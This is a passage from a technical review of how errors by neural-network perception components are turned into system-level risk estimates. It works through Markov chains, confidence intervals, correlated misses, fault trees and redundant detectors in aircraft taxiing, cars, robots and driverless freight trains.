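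Suppose instead that developers correct the network's errors on the 148 images where it classified a straight heading as a right one. Accuracy rises, but these errors hardly contributed to the risk. They made the aircraft turn left, and the network is very good at recognising a left heading, so the controller nearly always corrected the course in the next cycle.

| Heading classifier | Accuracy | Heading error within two cycles |
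|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 0.98% |
| 211 answers changed from "left" to "straight" | 70.0% | about 0.013% |
| 148 answers corrected | 71.3% | about 0.98% |

The first two classifiers have the same accuracy, but their risks differ by a factor of about 75. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would prefer the third. The comparison covers only the heading limit, and a full assessment would also need the risk of leaving the taxiway. Some of the changed answers would make the controller go straight where it previously turned right, so the aircraft would drift further right.

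### A car that must stop for pedestrians

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) had reached a similar conclusion for a car. They write requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs using words such as "always" and "eventually". For every state of the car and every possible classifier output, their algorithm looks up the controller's reaction and adds the matching confusion matrix entry to the probability of the resulting transition. They prove that the resulting Markov chain gives the same probability of meeting a requirement as a direct definition over all runs.

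In their example, a road consists of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. If a pedestrian stands there, the car must stop in cell 56. If there is another object or nothing at all, it must not stop there. The classifier gives a new answer at each step, and the controller trusts it:

- After "pedestrian", the car brakes so as to stop in cell 56.
- After "object", it slows to one cell per step.
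- After "empty", it speeds up to its maximum.

The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15.

Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of ten cells per step. It then has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells takes it exactly to cell 56. During the first nine steps, the answer "object" does no harm because it also slows the car. Only the last answer has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping in time is therefore

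(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints this result as 0.895, but the formula gives about 0.09. The classifier recognises the pedestrian two times out of three, yet the car stops correctly in fewer than one run in ten. A slower car does much better with the same classifier because it has time to recover from an error, so whether the classifier is adequate depends on the car's speed.

Badithela and colleagues also varied two common measures of a classifier. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it recognises, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" answers that are right. Developers can often raise one at the expense of the other. If the three classes are equally common, their formulas give these error rates:

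| Recall | Precision | Pedestrians missed | Other scenes mistaken for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 3% |

High recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there, which violates another requirement. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either precision or recall cannot satisfy all the requirements. With the Markov chain, engineers can compare settings by their effect on each requirement. The 2021 version covers only static scenes, so the pedestrian never steps onto the road.

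### Risk from different starting states

The results so far assume a known starting state. In practice, an aircraft may begin slightly off centre. If b(s) is the probability of an error from state s, and x(s) is the probability of starting there, the overall risk is

Σ_s x(s) · b(s)

Watson and colleagues use this sum to compute the highest possible risk under given limits on the starting state, such as "in the centre with a probability of at least 0.9". They also use it to find all the starting conditions that keep the risk below a given maximum.

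One of their case studies is a simulated model of a small racing car that uses a laser scanner instead of a camera. A network estimates the car's state from 21 distance measurements. Watson and colleagues collected 1,000 simulated scans for every state in every kind of track segment to train the network, and as many again to measure its errors. An error in the system means that the car hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment. They calculated the highest possible risk for several tracks of four segments:

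| Track | At least 90% likely to start centred and straight | At least 90% likely to start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Four straights | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A designer could conclude that the car is much better suited to clockwise circuits and concentrate on improving left turns. The model leaves out any errors the controller might make in identifying the type of track segment, and these could add to the risks.

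Watson and colleagues analyse each kind of segment once and then multiply the resulting matrices, instead of building a new Markov chain for every track. The preparation took about six minutes for the racing car and 80 seconds for TaxiNet. For a TaxiNet run of 64 stretches with 20 steps each, analysing the whole chain in PRISM took eight minutes. The same technique lets them give each lighting condition its own confusion matrix.

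### Designing the controller around the errors

In the examples above, the controller is fixed and acts as if every estimate were correct. A controller that takes the error rates into account can do better. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method called DeepDECS, first published as a preprint in 2022, that searches for such controllers. It has three stages:

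1. Measure the network's errors on a test set.
2. Take a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception and add the errors to it. The controller's decisions may now depend only on the network's answer, and no longer on the true state.
3. Leave the decision probabilities open as parameters, and search for values that meet the requirements.

In the first case study, a robot drives between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either continues or waits and checks again. The robot must have at least a 90% probability of finishing without a collision, and its journey should also be short. In the model, the other machine is nearby 80% of the time, and when it is nearby, it is on a collision course 25% of the time.

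If the robot never waited, it would collide in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, which is too often. Suppose instead that it waits after every alarm. On 49,000 test inputs, the network missed 9.5% of collision courses and raised a false alarm in 22.4% of safe situations. One look then has three possible outcomes:

- collision: 0.2 × 0.095 = 1.9%
- wait and look again: 0.2 × 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.224 = 31.5%
- continue safely: the remaining 66.6%

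Because the robot looks again after every wait, the overall probability of a collision is 0.019/(1 − 0.315), or about 2.8%, which meets the requirement. The robot waits 0.46 times on average, compared with 0.25 times if the network made no errors. Other controllers wait after only some of the alarms, which saves time but causes more collisions. DeepDECS searches for the Pareto-optimal controllers, those for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in the other.

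The controller can also use a check on how trustworthy each answer is, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 80%. On the 28,843 test inputs that passed this check, the network raised a false alarm in 5% of safe situations, compared with 50% on the inputs that failed it. DeepDECS builds a separate confusion matrix for each group, so the robot can react differently to a confident alarm and an uncertain one.

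Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. In both of their case studies, the checks improved the balance between the two goals, and most of the gain came from the first check. They also prove that a controller with perfect perception can achieve anything that one with imperfect perception can. If no controller meets the requirements even with perfect perception, improving the network will not help, and engineers have to change the rest of the system or the requirements.

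In the second case study, a network classifies a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The controller must limit both the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. When Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right, the predicted risk and nuisance differed from the actual values, and none of the predicted results met both limits. DeepDECS found controllers with much better trade-offs.

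Searching for a controller takes far longer than analysing a fixed one. The search took up to an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the driver. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of classes and doubles with each additional check. *Controller Synthesis* does not show how well the method works for networks with many classes.

A controller synthesised by DeepDECS suits only the error rates it was designed for. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to networks that change during operation. After an update, the system measures the new network's errors and synthesises a new controller.

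## How far the estimated probabilities can be trusted

The Markov chains described so far treat measured error rates as exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two assumptions behind their TaxiNet model: the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see, and the mix of images does not change over time. The Markov chain also assumes that, given the true state, errors in successive images are independent. Real systems violate all three assumptions to some degree, and some violations change the risk estimate far more than others.

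### Small test sets

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. TaxiNet recognised 4,748 of 7,035 straight headings, so its true success rate is probably between 66% and 69%. The test set has only 398 images from the far left of the taxiway, and the network classified 101 of them correctly, which gives a wider interval of 21% to 30%. The test set has the fewest images near the edges, where an error is most dangerous.

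These uncertainties carry over to the result for the whole system. With perfect position estimates, the modelled aircraft left the taxiway within three cycles with a probability of 0.304 × 0.107 × 0.107, or about 0.35%. To be 95% confident in both rates at once, an analyst can use a 97.5% interval for each. These intervals are 29.2% to 31.6% for the first rate and 9.1% to 12.3% for the second. Repeating the multiplication with the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a probability between 0.24% and 0.48%.

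A tool called FACT computes a confidence interval for the probability that a whole Markov chain satisfies a property. The analyst leaves the estimated probabilities as parameters and supplies the counts from the confusion matrix, the property and a confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT on TaxiNet at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but could not analyse more than four steps within a two-hour limit. With fixed probabilities, PRISM had analysed 30 steps almost instantly. The team also considered fPMC, a newer tool designed to scale better, but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

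Where an interval is too wide, developers can narrow it by collecting more images for the rows of the confusion matrix with the fewest.

### Errors that never appeared in the test

TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model. The true rate could still be as high as 0.14% by the 3/n rule for n error-free tests, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p.

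This error would make the controller turn an aircraft that already points left further to the left. In the published model, the probability of exceeding the heading limit on that side within two cycles is about 5 in a million. Replacing the zero with 0.14% raises it more than 20-fold, to about 110 in a million. The total risk hardly changes, because errors on the right contribute almost all of the 0.98%. However, if developers fixed those errors, the remaining risk estimate would depend mainly on the zero, which the data do not support.

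FACT's intervals for TaxiNet do not include this risk, because Păsăreanu and colleagues left out transitions that never occurred in their data. They suggest that formal proofs could rule out such errors. For camera images, a proof would again require a mathematical description of every image the camera might take. More testing is simpler, but it lowers the upper limit on their probability only slowly.

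### Error rates that vary within one state

A state in a Markov chain stands for a range of real situations. For example, a car model might treat all obstacles between 30 and 40 metres away as one state with one detection rate, although the camera detects them more easily at 30 metres than at 40. If most obstacles in the test data are close to 30 metres away, the estimated rate will be too high for those close to 40.

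Cleaveland and colleagues allow for this as well as for limited data. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, which gives a range for each uncertain probability and lets the model checker pick the worst values. They construct it in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. This type of interval never has less than the stated confidence. For 95% confidence in all the bins together, the method divides the remaining 5% among them, so with 40 bins each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%.
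3. Fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, measure how much it changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

One of their test cases is a simulated detector whose true detection rate follows a known curve. The rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40, so the interval for a bin covering this range must be widened by 24 percentage points in each direction. A bin from 34 to 36 metres needs only 5 extra points. But narrow bins contain fewer measurements, so their intervals from step 2 are wider.

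Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of safe operation lies within the range that the model checker computes. The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation within each bin as actually exists. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies, but they do not prove it.

They then tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car using the object detector YOLO11 has to brake for a stationary red Toyota Prius. To measure detection rates, they drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 measurements. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the true crash probability is between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

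The full method's range contained this result for every bin width. Without the widening in step 3, the range was correct only for narrow bins. A model that used the measured detection rates directly, without intervals, never contained the true value, despite the 181,000 measurements. However, the full method's ranges become very wide, and therefore imprecise, for large bins. The experiment also doesn't cover other obstacles, which might be harder to detect than a red car.

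### Errors that repeat

A confusion matrix does not record whether errors cluster, as they tend to do in successive camera images. In the earlier braking example, the aircraft comes too close to the obstacle only if the classifier misses it in 21 images in a row. Suppose the classifier misses 8% of obstacles overall:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Overall miss rate | Probability of 21 misses in a row |
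|---|---|---|
| 8% (independent errors) | 8% | 0.08²¹ ≈ 10⁻²³ |
| 90% | 8% | 0.08 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1% |
| 100% | 8% | 8% |

All three classifiers have the same confusion matrix. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate that the system is far safer than any aircraft needs to be, even though the true risk could be one in a hundred or worse. A confidence interval for the 8% would not reveal this error.

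The TaxiNet sequence above has the same weakness. All three errors are the same wrong answer, "left". If one cause, such as low sun, could produce all of them, their joint probability could be as high as 10.7%, about thirty times the 0.35% calculated by assuming the errors are independent.

A Markov chain can represent repeated errors if its state also records whether the previous answer was correct, with a separate error rate for each case. Measuring these rates requires recorded image sequences rather than shuffled single images. Alternatively, the model can include the cause of the repeated errors, such as light that stays poor.

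### A separate model for each condition

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) suggested using different distributions for different contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. They compared this to hardware, which fails at different rates at different temperatures.

Watson and colleagues applied a similar idea to TaxiNet. They divided its test images into bright and dark, and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The kind of error changed too. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight, the network got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and classified the heading as left in 44. In dark images, it classified the heading as left more often (621 images) than it got both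 right (499).

They therefore build one confusion matrix and one Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. Two quantities summarise it:

- A(s, s′) is the probability that a system starting in state s is in state s′ at the end, without an error on the way.
- b(s) is the probability of an error at some point in the scenario.

If one scenario follows another, their summaries combine as

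A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the risk of an error in the first scenario to the probability that an error occurs only in the second. In an example from the paper, a system in state 1 has a 20% risk of an error, a 60% chance of ending in state 1 and a 20% chance of ending in state 2. From state 2, the risk of an error is 10%. The risk of an error when the scenario runs twice from state 1 is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%.

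For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues computed the highest risk over two scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight:

| Light | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled model picks the lighting condition at random at every step, so it can switch between bright and dark from one step to the next. It overstates the risk in bright conditions tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. An operator who has only the pooled figure cannot tell how much safer the system would be if it ran only in good light.

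### Bounding the risk for any order of conditions

The operator may not know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues derive a rule for this case. It needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states, such as "at most 70% in state 1 and at most 70% in state 2". Suppose that for every scenario, a start that satisfies φ leads to an error with probability at most ε, and that a system without an error satisfies φ again at the end. Then the risk over k scenarios, in any order, is at most

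1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In the two-state example, the worst permitted start is 70% in state 1, with a risk of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. The paper gives 15%, which is slightly too low. The condition holds again afterwards, so the risk over five repetitions is at most 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%.

Watson and colleagues' search for suitable conditions produced these bounds:

| System and permitted scenarios | ε | Bound for four scenarios |
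|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, bright only | 1% | 3.9% |
| TaxiNet, bright or dark | 30.6% | 76.8% |
| F1Tenth car, straights only | 0% | 0% |
| F1Tenth car, right turns and straights | 13% | 42.7% |
| F1Tenth car, any segments | 74% | 99.5% |

For the F1Tenth car, the small racing car from the previous section, the result for straights is the most useful because the bound remains zero however long the track is. The other bounds soon approach 100%, partly because the rule assumes the worst permitted start for every scenario. When the order of the scenarios is known, multiplying the matrices gives a much tighter result. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse.

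Separate models also need more data. TaxiNet has 15 combinations of position and heading, so splitting 11,108 images between two lighting conditions leaves about 370 per combination on average. An error that never appears in 370 images could still have a rate of 0.8%. The method also covers only the conditions an expert has listed. Light changes gradually at dusk, and Watson and colleagues leave such continuous shifts to future work. Within each scenario, the model still treats successive errors as independent.

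### Checking the model in a new environment

Even a carefully built model may not fit the environment where the system will operate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how well an existing model fits data from a new environment. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they start with intervals for the error rates in the original environment, from which a model checker computes a lower limit on the probability of success. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original intervals.

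This second calculation is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of possible error rates and updates their plausibility with the data. In an invented example, the model allows a miss rate between 5% and 12%, and the classifier misses 10 of 100 obstacles at a new airport. If all miss rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within the interval is now about two thirds. A rate of 13% or 14% would also fit the data quite well.

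The result is a nested guarantee of the form "with probability 1 − γ, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β". Here, 1 − γ is the probability that the model applies, and 1 − β is the lowest success rate the system should have if it does. Wider intervals make the model more likely to apply but lower the success rate it can guarantee.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from the closest starting point they tested. In simulations of the unchanged environment, the agent always succeeded.

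They then shifted the position estimates to imitate a new environment:

| Environment | Simulated success rate | Reported probability that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0% |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. The smallest was 2.45 units, while the agent only has to come within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts, for which an operator would most need the check, because they could not tell whether these were inside or outside the model's range.

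The reported probabilities are also weaker than the guarantee suggests. They are medians over all the tiles, so the model may fit poorly in almost half of them, possibly including those next to the barrier. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the lowest value unreliable. However, their theorem applies only to a stricter method. Even the lowest value would not be enough, because the error rates in all the tiles have to lie within their intervals at once. If each of 576 tiles independently had a 99% chance of meeting this condition, the chance that all of them met it would be only 0.3%.

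In the second case study by Peper and colleagues, a car has to gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill, and a vision network estimates its position. The model has 1,008 states and guarantees success with a probability of 99.9% from two reported starting states. Both are easy cases because the car is already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation and also consider checking each state separately an inefficient use of data.

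### From local robustness to a failure probability

The methods above count wrong answers on test images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also examine how the network behaves around each image. Local robustness says nothing about how often a system will meet a particular kind of input, so they weight it by the operational profile. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

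failure probability = Σᵢ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (share of cell i that the network misclassifies)

Each cell has to be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct answer. The method estimates the second factor by drawing random points from the cell and counting the wrong answers. A formal robustness proof can replace some of this sampling.

In their introductory example, a network classifies points in a square into two classes. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, just below the estimated distance that separates the classes. On average, the network misclassifies 0.30% of a cell. Weighting the cells by the operational profile gives a higher failure probability, 0.49%, because inputs are common near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur.

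The ordinary test error, however, is 1.8%, almost four times as high. Part of the difference may come from how the method treats cells with no labelled points, which are the majority. It assumes that the network's most frequent answer in such a cell is correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network fails across whole regions, and suggest asking people to label more points.

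Images would need far too many cells. Even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image had only two ranges of brightness, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They use these numbers to estimate how common each kind of image is, then test robustness around a random selection of images and take a weighted average of the results.

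This makes the calculation feasible but weakens the result in several ways:

- The compression may discard what causes errors. In a case study with an underwater vehicle, it preserved the objects but blurred the background.
- The method assumes that all inputs near an image are equally likely. This describes random pixel noise better than glare or murky water, which change many pixels together.
- The data may not match the operational profile, since developers often collect similar numbers of images for each class, however rare some classes are in practice.
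- The final uncertainty covers only the random selection of images. It leaves out errors in the estimated profile and in the robustness tests.

The estimate can still help developers compare networks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training may have made that network less reliable overall.

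Using the number as a failure probability in a safety analysis requires more caution. It applies to one random image and is based on the assumption that successive inputs are independent, so it does not measure how likely a classifier is to miss the same obstacle 21 times in a row.

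## Classifier errors in fault trees and redundant designs

A fault tree can represent a learned component's error as a basic event such as "the network misses the obstacle". A single error of this kind rarely causes an accident, because most systems combine the outputs for several images, and some also combine several sensors or networks. An accident usually requires enough of these outputs to be wrong together, and the probability of that depends heavily on whether the errors share a cause.

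### A misclassification as a basic event

The basic events in an aircraft fault tree are normally hardware failures. Engineers leave out software errors because aviation standards address them through a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development must be, rather than through a failure probability.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective for learned components. The paper's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the area ahead, and a neural network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also brake automatically, but the analysis covers only the warning. Pilots should see the signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure,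 with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

The top event of the fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. The flight warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the learned component can each cause it alone, because the system has a single channel. A warning can be missing while every part of the system is working, so Pai corrects an earlier safety assessment that had treated a missing warning as a loss of the function.

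The tree leaves out errors in the conventional software, as is standard practice. But it includes "failure to confirm a sign" as a basic event, even though this is insufficient performance and not a hardware failure. Pai acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice. The justification, as for the error rate that Bensalem and colleagues define, is that the randomness comes from the images, not from the network.

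The learned component's share of the risk is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight involves two signs, so Pai halves the figure and requires fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

### From missed signs to missed images

The maximum taxi speed is 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. Since the system has to recognise signs from up to 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The system examines 12 images in this period and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them.

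The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If each image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. The total reaches the objective at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The network must therefore detect a sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one.

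The tolerable miss rate depends on how many detections the system needs. The same formula gives these limits:

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |

A low threshold makes a weak network acceptable, but it also makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false detections to future work and says the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

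The next step is to decide how many test images are needed to check the miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality, in a version that covers errors in both directions, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets the acceptable risk δ to 0.001 and the acceptable gap ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1. These values require 26,393 images. Using the full distance of 0.024 would reduce the number to about 6,600 but leave no safety margin. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, so other methods may need fewer images.

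However, the samples have to be independent, and 12 images of the same sign are not, so strictly the test needs images from 26,393 separate encounters with signs.

### When the misses come together

The 12 images come from little more than a second of taxiing. If low sun or worn paint hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the others too. Pai concedes that the independence assumption does not hold, because the images form a correlated series and the network has no memory or randomness.

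The effect on the result is large. All the following cases have the same miss rate of 10% per image:

| How the misses are spread | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| Never more than six in one set of 12 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.005% |
| All 12 images of a sign, or none | 10% |
| Exactly seven images of a sign, or none | 17% |

If all 12 images fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. The last case is the worst possible, because each missed sign requires only the minimum number of image failures.

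Pai argues that the requirements remain valid because the binomial model only defines them. Engineers must then verify them with realistic, correlated images, including the requirement of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations. Checking that requirement would expose correlated misses, but checking the 10% limit for single images would not, because a network can meet that limit and still miss every image of one sign in ten. Pai also calls the derived requirements the minimum, because random behaviour lies between always right and always wrong. But a network with a 10% miss rate can do much worse than random if its misses are concentrated on particular signs.

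More than about one unrecognisable sign in 6,700 would exceed the objective. Independent misses use up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of it, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for signs that the network misses in every image.

Engineers could test the number of missed signs directly. By the 3/n rule, about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the objective is met. For 99.9% confidence, which matches the δ in the single-image test, they would need about 34,500 encounters. This is not much more than the 26,393 encounters needed to check the per-image rate, and the direct test requires no assumption about how misses are spread within an encounter.

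For a more serious hazard with an objective of 10⁻⁷, the direct test would take 30 million encounters. Under the binomial formula, which assumes that misses are independent, a network could miss about 4% of images and still meet the objective. Nearly all of the claimed safety would then come from that assumption.

### A freight train with six detection channels

Another way to reduce the risk is to use several detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this to freight trains that run without staff on board (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4). The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The limit for this hazard is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is less strict than for a passenger train because a collision endangers fewer people. The analysis covers speeds up to 120 km/h because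 nobody has published reliable error rates for faster trains.

The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one, and signals a fault if the two disagree for long.

In the fault tree, a module can miss an obstacle in two main ways. Either the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, or both channels fail at once, through their sensors or their image analysis. Gleirscher and colleagues include misclassifications in the tree but exclude design errors in the conventional parts, because those parts must be developed to the highest railway safety level.

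They then build a continuous-time Markov chain, in which transitions occur at given rates. The environment presents an obstacle or a degraded image, both channels process it, and the voter compares their outputs. The two channels' miss probabilities remain parameters, so the model checker returns a formula that engineers can fill in once they have measured values. In the example, sensor and voter faults have little effect, and the module's miss probability is essentially the product of the two channels' miss probabilities.

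Published tests suggest that neither kind of image analysis currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. The example assumes 4% for each channel, and an obstacle or degraded image twice in 24 hours. If all misses are independent, the results are as follows:

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two channels | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
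| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Gleirscher and colleagues propose the design with three modules, whose rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit. Two modules would narrowly exceed the limit. For a single module, the paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its stated inputs give 0.0016 × 2/24, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake does not affect the final figure, which the paper calculates directly from 0.0016³.

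The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear, so a false alarm in any of the six channels can stop it. The assessment does not calculate how often this would happen.

### Misses that all three modules share

The three modules look at the same track in the same weather. Suppose that 1% of a module's misses come from a cause that affects all three. The rate of shared misses is then

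0.01 × 0.0016 × 2/24 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about 13 times the limit. Almost all the risk now comes from shared misses, so the original figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ no longer matters. To stay within the limit, the modules could share at most 0.075% of their misses, or about one in 1,300.

Channels can also fail together without any fault in common, simply because some obstacles are harder to see than others. In an invented example, 2% of obstacles are hard, such as a dark object in deep shadow, and each channel misses half of them. Each channel misses about 3% of the others, so its overall rate is still 4%. Suppose also that for any given obstacle, the six channels err independently. The probability that all six miss a hard obstacle is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, and the overall hazard rate is

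0.02 × (1/64) × 2/24 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is 260 times the limit, although no channel influences another and each has exactly the error rate that the paper assumes.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it allows each channel only one attempt to recognise each obstacle. A real train takes many images as it approaches and may later recognise an obstacle it missed at first. But later recognition leaves less time to brake, and a freight train needs a long distance to stop.

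The car standard ISO 26262 classifies a hardware fault as safe if harm requires three or more independent faults. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) suggests that wrong answers from three or more redundant learned components could count as safe in the same way. The components should differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. These differences may well reduce shared errors, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for how independent the components must be, and different teams can still build networks that perform poorly on the same dark objects.

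Gleirscher and colleagues likewise use a rule from the railway standard EN 50129 to argue that their system need not detect triple faults. They point out that the standard accepts redundancy as an argument for fail-safe design only for random hardware faults, not for errors from imperfect training. They therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include such errors.

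### Testing whether two channels err independently

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that their result depends on independence and propose a statistical check for the two channels of a module:

1. Run both channels on the same series of obstacle images.
2. For each answer, use an explanation algorithm to find the pixels that were essential for it.
3. Apply a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two variables are related, to the two sets of pixel patterns.
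4. If the patterns are related, retrain the network or change its structure.

If the patterns are independent, they conclude that the misses are independent too and multiply the two miss probabilities.

This conclusion does not follow. A later report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of one channel that recognises a vehicle by its wheels and another that recognises it by its radiator grille. The channels use different pixels, as the check requires, but both can miss a vehicle when darkness hides its wheels and grille, and both can miss a fallen tree because it has neither.

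The check can also reject good channels. Two accurate detectors both rely on pixels where the obstacle is, so their patterns will be related even if their rare misses are not. A chi-squared test is also impractical on the raw patterns, because it compares how often each combination of values occurs, and a grid of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. Engineers would have to simplify the patterns drastically before running the test.

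Counting the images that both channels miss would be more informative. In 10,000 obstacle images, two channels that each miss 4% would both miss about 16 if their errors were independent, but about 59 in the invented example with hard obstacles.

Counting shared misses works less well for the small overlaps between modules that matter here. Each module misses only about 16 of the 10,000 obstacles, so if 1% of these misses are shared, the expected number of shared misses is 0.16. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, all three modules may miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times per million obstacles. Showing this directly would take about 2.5 million independent obstacle images, none of them missed by all three modules.

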